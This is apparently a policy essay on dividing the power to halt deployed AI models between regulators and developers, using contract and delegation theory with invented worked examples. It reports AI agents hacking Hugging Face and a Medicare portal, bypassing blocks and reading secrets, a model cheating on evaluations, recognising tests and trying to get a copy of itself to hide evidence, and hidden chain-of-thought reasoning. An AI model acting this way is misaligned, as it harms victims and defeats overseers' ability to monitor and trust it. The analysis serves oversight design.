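# Who may halt a deployed AI model: dividing the power between regulator and developer when the warning signs cannot be verified

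## What it means to halt a deployed model, and who could decide

A deployed AI model is one that people or other systems are using, whether the public reaches it through an app or the developer's own staff run it internally. Halting such a model can mean restricting it, suspending it or, in the strongest form, shutting it down completely. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes halts by companies and by governments. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist output, and in June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models.

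The decision whether to halt a deployed model usually has to be made before the facts are known. A tester may find a way around the model's safeguards, or an engineer may notice it contacting a server it had no reason to contact. Working out what such a warning means can take weeks, during which the model stays in use. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), notes that the people able to halt a model may have to choose before they have all the information. Aviation regulators have faced the same problem. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the type within days, before any finding of cause. By Perez's account, it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act; China's had done so two days earlier.

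### What a halt can reach

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's technology policy center CSET, describes a range of levels at which someone can intervene, from the chips and buildings up to the software and networks through which a model acts. The phrase "kill switch", common in the press and in the titles of bills, suggests only a single control. Each level allows both narrow and broad measures. An engineer can block one internet address or cut the links between many, and can disconnect a single chip or a whole data center. Broader measures may disrupt more people who had nothing to do with the danger.

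The narrowest way to halt a model that customers use over the internet is to close one account, which suits cases where the developer knows who is misusing the model. A developer can also withhold one capability from everybody. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, which are filters that sort incoming requests, and used them to send questions touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. A developer can add such a filter after release, when a new danger comes to light.

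Cutting off a model's tools is a further step. An AI agent is a model joined to a program that lets it act, for example by running code or moving money. The model only produces output. If a user asks it to send an email, it outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. An engineer can therefore leave the model running and revoke the program's passwords, after which the model's requests to that account have no effect. Perez calls losing tool access a "soft" stop and reserves "hard" for measures that revoke the system's identity and authorizations altogether.

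The broadest halt ends all inference, the term for running a model to produce output. This can be easy if one company controls the servers. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but he thought a global one almost impossible. Large services usually run across data centers in many parts of the world, with backup systems that preserve work through an outage, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). A developer that controls all of these data centers can still refuse every request at the point where users connect.

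Even a complete halt of one model may leave the harmful activity going. The program around a model, called its harness, may be only 20 or 30 lines of code, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, a newspaper report from September 2026. If the harness loses its connection to one company's model, it can switch to a competitor's. Instructions that an agent has already sent and tasks it has already scheduled also remain in effect after the halt, so someone has to find and cancel each one. Stopping an agent is therefore a little like shutting down a chemical plant, which operators do in a set sequence because an abrupt stop can cause a chemical release.

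### Openly released weights

All these measures assume that the model runs somewhere the person ordering the halt can reach. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. If a developer keeps the weights private, every request passes through a point it controls, and it can refuse them all. But some developers publish their weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on these "open-weight" models, explains that publication lets others reuse, modify or adapt the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy without going through the developer. The developer can still close its own service and take down the download page, but copies that others already have will keep working.

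Building an off switch into the copy does not help much. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for businesses, a switch on a local device works only if someone can reach the device from outside and the user has not disabled the mechanism. Courts cannot easily get the copies deleted either. Perez gives the example of Everalbum, a photo company that the US Federal Trade Commission ordered in 2021 to delete face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. The order relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had complied, because outsiders cannot readily confirm that a model is gone, and further training can make a derivative hard to recognize. Such an order would be harder to enforce for openly released weights, because Everalbum was a single known company, whereas nobody has a list of everyone who holds a copy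 of the weights and would have to swear to deleting it.

For an open-weight model, then, the most important decision is whether to publish it, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should make that decision. The question of who may halt a deployed model mostly concerns models that stay on servers with identifiable operators.

### Ability and authority

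Halt authority is the right to decide whether a deployed model is halted. Often a different party has the technical ability to carry out that decision. Feldgoise and colleagues call the party with technical control at a given level the "intervention owner", and stress that it need not be the developer and may be a cloud company that rents out the servers.

The authority to halt a model is of little use in an emergency without the means to do it. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that if the United States had to stop an escaped AI system tomorrow by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly. Cutting the grid connection might not work anyway, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating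 on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, addresses both issues, at least for developers. According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), it would require them to keep the ability to halt their models and let the secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

Perez divides any power to stop a machine into four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence suffices, and whose knowledge counts. These are easy to answer for an escalator, which has a red button that anyone present may press and a hazard that anyone can see and recognize. At a refinery the answers are more demanding but still definite, because trained operators act on thresholds that engineers have written into technical standards. For AI agents the answers are unclear. The developer, the business that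 deploys the model and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system. The developer largely judges what counts as evidence, and knowledge of the risk is divided among developer, deployer and user. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) find much the same gaps in the current push for kill switches: it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

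Perez also tried to measure whether the technology or the authority to stop a system is more often missing. He had two language models from rival companies code some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. In 972 of these, nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but either legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing.

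A coding rule raised the legal share of those totals by counting deepfakes and similar content on platforms as gaps in the law. The two coders also agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of incidents. Among systems acting with real autonomy, the pattern reverses, and the technical means to stop the system was missing in 30 of 35 cases. The figures support the claim that the ability to halt a system is often present without the authority, or the authority without the ability, but they are a poor guide to which will be missing when a powerful new model misbehaves.

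The same data give some indication of who decides in practice. Of the 241 incidents in which a system was stopped, a company or other private body withdrew it in 76, a government agency or executive ordered the stop in 58, and a court did so in 41. A platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34. Automatic cutoffs inside the system, the nearest thing to a literal kill switch, stopped it in the remaining 32.

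### Missed halts and false halts

Whoever decides can err by leaving a dangerous model running (a missed halt) or by stopping a safe one (a false halt). Measures that make one error less likely tend to make the other more likely. Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing. Perez uses this episode to show that even the simplest stop needs somebody to weigh the two risks.

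A missed halt and a false halt harm different people. Most of the harm from a missed halt falls on outsiders, such as a company whose network an agent breaks into, though the developer suffers part of it through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. If the halt is false, the developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, and customers who have built the model into their work are also hurt. Mondaq notes that users in the United Kingdom lost access without warning when the US government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026. Losing access would have hurt them whether or not the order was justified.

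Such losses can outlast the halt. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the suspension, faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the industry did not return to its previous state. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits for new wells fell sharply, and Perez records that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

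How losses are divided between the developer and the rest of society affects when the developer would halt a model. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, D the loss from a missed halt and F the loss from a false one. Halting is worthwhile when pD is greater than (1 − p)F, or when p is greater than F/(F + D). Suppose, with invented figures, that D is 90 and F is 10. Society as a whole should then halt the model once the chance of danger passes 10 percent. Now suppose that the developer would bear only 12 of the 90 but 8 of the 10. Its own threshold is 8/(8 + 12), or 40 percent. If the chance of danger is 25 percent, a developer that considers only its own losses keeps the model running, though halting it would be better for society as a whole. Vermeer made the same point to Hall, saying that a company's incentives work against using a kill switch even where building one is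 trivial.

A regulator answers for harm to the public and may set a better threshold, but that does not mean it should decide. It also needs an estimate of p, and the developer normally has the evidence.

### Private, observable and verifiable information

A signal is any evidence about how dangerous a deployed model is. Economists who study contracts ask who has seen a signal and who could prove it. A signal is private if only one party has it, observable if all the parties concerned can see it, and verifiable if one of them could prove it to a court or another outside decision-maker.

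Suppose a developer's log shows that during one night a model working as an agent tried 400 times to open files outside its assigned folder. The anomaly is private while only the developer's engineers have read the log, and becomes observable once the regulator's staff have read it too. The regulator demands a halt, the developer refuses, and the dispute goes before a judge. One expert testifies that the agent had a wrong file path and kept retrying. Another testifies that it was looking for a way out. The judge can verify that the log is genuine and that it records 400 attempts, but cannot tell whether the attempts mean danger. The danger is therefore not verifiable, even if the developer and the regulator have both privately come to believe that the model is dangerous.

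Because of this gap, a law or a license cannot simply require a halt "when the model is dangerous" and leave the courts to enforce it. Economists call a contract incomplete when it cannot specify what the parties must do in every event, either because nobody can foresee all the events or because no court could tell which of them had occurred. It then matters a great deal who has the right to decide in the events the contract does not cover. The rules for halting an AI model are incomplete in the same way, whether they are in a contract, a license or a statute.

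Should the authority to halt a model always stay with one party, either the developer or the regulator, or should it pass from one to the other when a signal appears? If a halt or a transfer of authority depends on a trigger, meaning a condition written into the law or the contract, what can that condition refer to when no court can verify the danger?

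## The warning signs, and why outsiders cannot check them

A trigger has to refer to some piece of evidence, because nobody can observe the danger of a deployed model directly. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems in use, defines a system's risk as the expected harm from its behavior over a stated period, R = Σ L(ω)p(ω), where L(ω) is the harm from a possible outcome ω and p(ω) is its probability. The monitor estimates this risk from how the system interacts with its surroundings, because it has no direct access to the probabilities or the harms. Banerjee and Raju prove guarantees for the monitor, but these hold only under listed assumptions, which a developer that disliked the estimate could dispute.

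Evidence about a deployed model comes from tests, incidents, reported bypasses of safeguards, usage logs and the model's own written reasoning. These signals differ in who sees them first and what an outsider would need to confirm them.

### The kinds of signal

A capability test measures what a model can do, and a behavior test measures what it tends to do. The developer usually sees the results first, because it can test the model before anyone else has it. After release, outsiders can repeat a published test on the public version, but that version may have filters that hide what the model could do without them. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it both the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. Two testers may get different results even from the same model, because the exact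 wording of the instructions can affect its behavior.

When an incident happens while a model is in use, the developer may notice the model doing something odd, or a victim may notice an intruder. Nobody can rerun the incident as they could a test, because it happened once, on systems the victim has probably repaired since. To confirm it, an outsider needs the victim's records, which show the damage, and the developer's records, which show what the model did.

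A bypass is a way of making requests so that a model gives help its safeguards should have blocked. Any user may be the first to find one. Bypasses are the easiest warning sign to reproduce, because the finder can share the exact requests for others to try, at least until the developer updates its filters. But a successful demonstration proves only that a safeguard failed. According to Perez, Anthropic called the bypass in the Claude Fable 5 dispute narrow and already known, so the disagreement was about how much it mattered.

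Usage logs record the requests a model received and the actions it took. Normally only the developer can read them, and even the developer may not have read them. After its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI began searching its records for similar cases. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* puts the records at roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), and OpenAI expects the review to take months. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the review costs the company more than $500,000 a day. A regulator that received the whole archive would need similar resources to search it, and would still have to trust that nothing was missing.

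Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read this text for signs that a model is about to cheat or conceal something. Its value depends on how the developer trained the model. METR commends OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, because penalizing incriminating reasoning could teach a model to leave it out. An outsider who obtains the raw text, as METR did, therefore also needs to know the model's training history, and usually has to rely on the developer's account of it.

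### How the scoring rule changes the result

METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures and gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the figure above 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this spread to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. Discarding the attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left several of the most informative long tasks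 with no data. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement.

Either way of scoring the attempts is defensible. A model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can do the work, but if the worry is that a model will break into systems, finding a hidden key is some evidence that it can. If a law required a halt at a time horizon of 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would stay in use under METR's standard method and go offline under the other two. A judge could verify that METR had run the tests and applied its method correctly, but would have no obvious way to decide whether the method was the right one. Writing the scoring rule into the law would settle which number to use, but that number might still be a poor measure of the danger.

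METR concluded that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the outside evaluator relied partly on the developer's evidence.

### The Medicare delay

Even a clear signal may arrive too late to help much. On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an experimental model that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. According to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had assigned the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the model bypassed the block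 and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers described the portal as non-sensitive and the impact as relatively minor.

OpenAI learned of the break-in only in August, when the review that followed the Hugging Face attack reached the June records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the rest of the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the case by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on September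 19.

Twelve weeks passed between the break-in and the email, a delay Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called "way too long". OpenAI did not know what had happened for the first eight weeks, so emailing sooner could have cut the delay by four weeks at most. If the episode had pointed to a serious danger in the model, OpenAI would not have known to halt it until August, and nobody outside the company would have known until September.

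The email was also wrong, or at least incomplete. It said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords and similar keys, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on September 18. Ten days later OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia*, an apology and a fuller account of the incident. The version carried by IT-Online lists credentials among what the model had retrieved. Services Australia did have one independent check, its own logs, which its security team searched for anything the model had done beyond what OpenAI had reported, according to Information Age. But the logs could not show what the model had done outside the agency's systems.

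### Who knew what about the Hugging Face intrusion

In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the victim knew about the breach almost at once but could not tell who was behind it. Between July 11 and July 13, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, still without knowing who was responsible.

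OpenAI's August technical report describes what its staff knew at each point. On July 17 they contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but the staff saw no connection to Hugging Face. They made the connection on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and it recognized the outside account from its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

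Until the two companies compared records, Hugging Face did not know what had caused the damage it had seen, and OpenAI did not know that a system it controlled was responsible. A regulator that read the July 16 announcement would have learned of a serious attack, but not which developer to order to stop.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings and misjudged them. On June 27 a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in the same kind of hacking test. The agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5 colleagues found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service and closed off that route. Testing resumed on July 7, and a day later agents had reached the internet by another route. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to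 an earlier response. Better access alone would therefore not have been enough, because an inspector who read the June 27 alert would still have had to recognize its importance when the people who ran the system did not.

The agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Anyone relying on that tool's records would want to know whether the agents could have interfered with them.

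Some questions of responsibility remained open even after everyone knew whose agents had caused the incident. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how Hugging Face revised its account as evidence came in. On July 30, Hugging Face corrected its published account of third parties' roles to say that the hacking test's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's use of it, and that an unknown outsider had set up one of the systems involved.

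### When a model recognizes a test

A model that detects cues that it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment, so its test results may not be a reliable guide to its behavior in use. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not quantify how much this affected the results.

METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI would catch worse misbehavior, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly and OpenAI caught and reported it. METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

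An invented example shows how this weakens a test. Suppose an official puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20 percent, and that 90 percent of dangerous models fail a certain test but only 10 percent of safe ones do. If the model passes, the chance of danger falls to (0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 3 percent. Now suppose dangerous models often recognize the test, so that only 20 percent of them fail it. A pass then lowers the chance of danger only to about 18 percent. In the earlier example, society did best to halt a model once the chance of danger exceeded 10 percent. By that threshold, the official should halt a model that passes in the second case but not in the first, and has no direct way of telling which case applies.

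If tests are the only evidence, a developer could fairly object that no result would satisfy an official who treats a failure as proof of danger and a pass as a sign of concealment. METR thinks that finding out whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

### What the developer chooses to test and publish

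The developer also has a large say in what outsiders see. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

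A developer can also narrow an investigation by setting its dates. OpenAI asked METR and a second independent group, Redwood Research, to analyze only the events of July 7 to July 13 in the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The June 27 alert and the agents' first use of the message board in May fell outside that window. OpenAI disclosed both in its report, but the account of how it handled them is the company's own.

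The developer also decides when to report and how much detail to give. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that in late July the victim's account was much fuller than the developer's. OpenAI's 37-page report followed on August 26 and identifies one affected company only as "Organization 1".

Developers can have good reasons to leave details out of a report. A victim may not want publicity, and a full description of an attack could help someone repeat it. METR considers it valuable that developers can share technical details with evaluators in confidence. But an outsider cannot tell from a gap in a report whether the developer was protecting someone else or itself.

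### Why disclosure may discourage testing

If a bad result can lead to a halt, the developer may prefer not to run the test. In the earlier example, the developer bore 12 of the 90 lost in a missed halt and 8 of the 10 lost in a false one. Its threshold for halting was therefore a 40 percent chance of danger, while society's was 10 percent. Suppose the chance of danger is 8 percent, so a regulator using society's threshold leaves the model running. A new test would raise an alarm one time in five, and an alarm would raise the chance of danger to 25 percent. If there were no alarm, the chance would fall to just under 4 percent.

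Suppose the developer must report the test result. If there is no alarm, the model keeps running, as it would have without the test. If there is an alarm, the regulator halts the model. The developer's expected loss is then 6 (a 75 percent chance of losing 8 needlessly), compared with 3 if the model kept running (a 25 percent chance of losing 12). Since the alarm comes one time in five, the test raises the developer's expected loss by 0.6 and brings it no benefit. For society, the same halt cuts the expected loss from 22.5 to 7.5, which makes the test worth 3 on average. A developer that considered only its own losses would skip the test, and would then have no bad result that anyone could demand to see.

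The argument weakens when a test could reveal a greater danger. An alarm that raised the chance above 40 percent would also be useful to the developer, who would then want to stop the model too. The prospect of a halt is therefore likely to discourage testing most when the tests give moderate warnings. Developers also need tests to improve their models, whatever a regulator might do with the results.

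OpenAI's conduct in 2026 only partly fits the theory. It told METR about internal incidents, and The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* quotes OpenAI's policy for cases where its models expose a possible security weakness: "we err on the side of notification." But OpenAI began the review that produced most of these notices only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

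The table compares the signals. The "verifiable" column lists what a court could establish about each signal. In every row, this is not enough to establish how dangerous the model is.

| Signal | Observable | Verifiable | Open to manipulation by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and behavior tests | By the developer first; by outsiders if they can use the same version of the model | The score under a stated scoring rule | Yes, through the choice of tests, of model version and of results to publish |
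| Incidents in use | By the victim or the developer, and not always by both | The damage; also the source, if records from both sides match | Partly; it can delay or trim its notice but cannot change the victim's records |
| Reported bypasses | By anyone who has the requests and access to the model | That the bypass works, until the developer updates its filters | Little, if outsiders have recorded a demonstration |
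| Usage logs | By the developer alone, unless it shares them | That a particular record is genuine, but hardly that the set is complete | Yes, through what it records, keeps and hands over |
| Written reasoning | By the developer and any evaluators it admits | What the text was, but not whether it reflects why the model acted | Yes, since training can remove incriminating text |

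## Leaving the decision with one party

The simplest arrangement permanently gives either the developer or the regulator the power to halt the model, regardless of the signals. The developer is biased toward keeping the model running, and the regulator has too little information. A worked example helps show which weakness does more harm.

### An example with one hundred warnings

All the figures in this example are invented. Society loses 10 from a false halt and 190 from a missed halt. Let q be the probability that the deployed model is dangerous after a warning has come in. Society should halt the model when q is above 10/(10 + 190), or 5 percent.

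The developer bears the whole loss of 10 from a false halt but only a tenth of the 190 in harm from a missed one, or 19. It therefore halts only when q is above 10/(10 + 19), or about 34 percent. The public will blame the regulator for the full 190 from a missed halt, but the regulator bears only 4 of the 10 lost in a false halt, because most of that loss falls on the company and its customers. Its threshold is therefore 4/(4 + 190), or about 2 percent. If either party decides alone according to its own preferences, the developer will halt too rarely and the regulator will halt too readily.

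Suppose 100 warnings arrive. In 80 of them q is 1 percent, in 15 it is 20 percent, and in 5 it is 60 percent. The developer knows q for each warning, but the regulator knows only that a warning has arrived and that q averages 6.8 percent. Since that average is above 2 percent, the regulator halts the model every time.

Under the ideal rule, the model keeps running after the 80 mildest warnings, with an expected loss of 0.01 × 190 = 1.9 each, or 152 in all. It stops after the 15 moderate warnings, with an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8 each, or 120 in all, and after the 5 most serious, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 each, or 20 in all. The total is 292, or 2.92 per warning.

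The developer makes the same choices except on the 15 middling warnings, where it keeps the model running at a loss of 0.2 × 190 = 38 each. This raises the total loss on those warnings from 120 to 570 and the average loss per warning to 7.42. The uninformed regulator handles those 15 correctly but also halts the model on the 80 mildest warnings, where the loss is then 9.9 each instead of 1.9. Its average loss per warning is 9.32.

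| Who decides | Warnings that lead to a halt | Average cost per warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule | 20% and 60% | 2.92 |
| Developer, who sees q | 60% only | 7.42 |
| Regulator, who sees only the average | All | 9.32 |
| Regulator, who sees q | 20% and 60% | 2.92 |
| Nobody (the model always runs) | None | 12.92 |

A regulator that could see q would match the ideal rule exactly, even though its threshold is wrong, because none of the warnings falls between 2 and 5 percent. Information can therefore matter more than bias. Showing the regulator what the developer knows would save 6.40 per warning, while removing the developer's bias would save 4.50. The regulator would do just as well if it could only separate the 80 mildest warnings from the rest.

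The ranking of the two parties is less robust. If the harm from a missed halt were 240 instead of 190, and the developer still bore a tenth of it, the developer's average would rise to 9.32 and the two would tie. A regulator that sees q but needs time to act also does no better than a developer acting at once if about 40 percent or more of the harm happens before the model stops.

### Asking the developer for advice

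A regulator that cannot see q could keep the decision and ask the developer for advice, but this achieves little in the example. The developer wants to keep the model running after both the 1 percent and the 20 percent warnings, so it calls all 95 harmless. Their average q is 4 percent, which is above the regulator's threshold of 2 percent, so the regulator halts anyway. A regulator with society's threshold of 5 percent would accept the advice, but it would then halt only on the 5 most serious warnings, as the developer would have, and the average cost would be 7.42.

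Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, prove a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank should approve a loan. If only the adviser has evidence, its advice either produces the same outcome as letting the adviser decide or has no effect. But when the decision-maker also has some evidence, asking for advice and keeping the final say is better than handing over the decision, even if the decision-maker would hand over only the cases in which its own evidence left it unsure. A regulator with independent tests or access to victims' records therefore has a good reason to keep the authority to halt a model.

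Whoever decides can often restrict a model without shutting it down completely, for example by closing accounts or withholding a capability. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines what an informed but biased adviser will reveal when the decision is a matter of degree. It finds that the adviser divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in, because the decision-maker could not believe anything more exact. The advice becomes more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together.

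A simple case shows how much harm this vagueness does. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani 2000) works it out for investors and financial advisers who earn commissions, and the same arithmetic applies here. Let x be the best amount of freedom to give a model, from 0 for a complete shutdown to 1 for no restriction, with every value equally likely. The developer knows x but always prefers slightly more freedom, x + b. The public's loss is the square of the distance between the freedom the model gets and x.

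Suppose b is 0.1. If the regulator believed exact reports, a developer that knew x to be 0.4 would report 0.5. The regulator can work this out, so it won't believe exact reports. The most informative advice it can still believe has just two messages, "restrict it tightly" when x is below 0.3 and "leave it mostly free" when x is above. The regulator responds with the middle of the range indicated, 0.15 or 0.65. At x = 0.3 the developer's preferred level is 0.4, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to misreport.

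If the regulator decides using this advice, its expected loss is about 0.031. If the developer decides instead, the model always gets 0.1 too much freedom and the regulator's loss is b², or 0.01. A regulator with no information picks the middle, 0.5, and has an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Letting the developer decide therefore leaves the regulator with about a third of the loss it would expect from using the advice, because it loses more from the developer's vagueness than from its bias.

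Delegation remains better than an uninformed decision until b reaches about 0.29, where b² equals 1/12. Advice stops carrying any information sooner, at b = 0.25. Between those values, the developer cannot tell the regulator anything credible, but the regulator still does better by letting the developer decide. Dessein (2002) showed more generally, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, that delegation is better when the conflict of interest is small relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

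A cap on the developer's choices can help a little. In Ottaviani's case, the best cap lets the developer choose any level of freedom up to 1 − b. When b is 0.1, this lowers the expected loss from 0.01 to about 0.0087. The gain is larger when the two sides disagree more, but the regulator has to know how biased the developer is to set the right cap.

These results support developer control most clearly for graded measures, such as how strict a filter should be, when the developer's interests are fairly close to the public's. They give weaker support for leaving shutdowns to the developer. A shutdown is close to a yes-or-no decision, and for those decisions delegation never works better than advice that the regulator would follow. The developer also has the most to lose from a shutdown.

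### Formal and real authority

The analysis so far assumes that the developer knows the facts from the start. In practice, someone has to investigate a warning, and who holds the authority affects how hard each side investigates. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if the superior knows little and the two have similar enough aims, the superior does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority.

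In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate each spend effort to learn which of several options is best. Let E be the probability that the superior finds out. If the superior has formal authority, the subordinate's research matters only when the superior has learned nothing, so the subordinate's expected gain from finding out is (1 − E)b, where b here is its benefit from getting its preferred option. If the subordinate has formal authority, its expected gain is (1 − βE)b, where β is the fraction of that benefit it would get from the superior's preferred option. The second gain is larger whenever β is below 1, so the subordinate works harder when it has formal authority.

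To illustrate with invented numbers, let b be 0.8, E and β each be 0.5, and the subordinate's cost of effort be e²/2. The subordinate then has a 40 percent chance of learning the facts if its superior has the final say, and a 60 percent chance if the subordinate does. The superior gives up control over the choice in exchange for that extra initiative. In the full model, the superior also investigates less after giving up authority, because it can no longer impose a choice based on what it finds.

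A regulator with the power to halt an AI model may make the developer less inclined to investigate it, adding to the developer's existing reason to avoid tests. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out a paradox in the theory: someone with the right to intervene may get a better-informed agent by staying uninformed, because the agent then expects less interference. The paper is concerned with a person overseeing an AI system, but the same reasoning applies to a regulator overseeing a company. Staying uninformed would work badly in the example of the 100 warnings, where the regulator halts on 80 mild ones because of its ignorance.

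Aghion and Tirole limit the argument to decisions where nobody knows the right option beforehand. When both sides already know what counts as misconduct, such as cheating on taxes, closer supervision makes the subordinate behave better. A developer that hides a break-in by its agents is committing this kind of misconduct, but one trying to work out whether strange behavior is a fault or a threat doesn't yet know the right option. A regulator can therefore watch closely for concealment and still have reason to leave some technical judgments to the developer.

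Aghion and Tirole list an overloaded superior and an urgent decision among the circumstances that give a subordinate more real authority, even when the superior keeps formal authority. Both leave the superior little time to investigate. AI regulators are likely to be overloaded and to face urgent decisions. Even OpenAI needs months to review its own logs, and a halt may be useful only within hours.

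### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration had this problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. It could ground the aircraft at any time, but it depended on Boeing for much of what it knew and let Boeing employees do part of its certification work. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), Boeing withheld crucial information about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes. After the first crash, in October 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet. It kept the planes flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first.

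The FAA formally had control, but its decisions look much like those of a regulator that follows the manufacturer's advice. In the example of the 100 warnings, such a regulator gets the same result as the developer, 7.42. China's regulator, which was further from the design work, grounded the planes sooner. It acted like the uninformed regulator in the example, which has little information and bears little of the manufacturer's loss. Its decision was right in this case, and the FAA did not let the type return to service until November 2020.

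One case cannot establish how often an uninformed regulator would be right. After two crashes of a new aircraft within five months, the chance of a common fault was plainly high, so regulators needed little technical knowledge. A bypass of an AI model's safeguards, or an alert from a monitoring tool, is usually more ambiguous. The episode does show that giving a regulator formal authority changes little if its information still comes from the company it regulates.

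### Why people keep the decision

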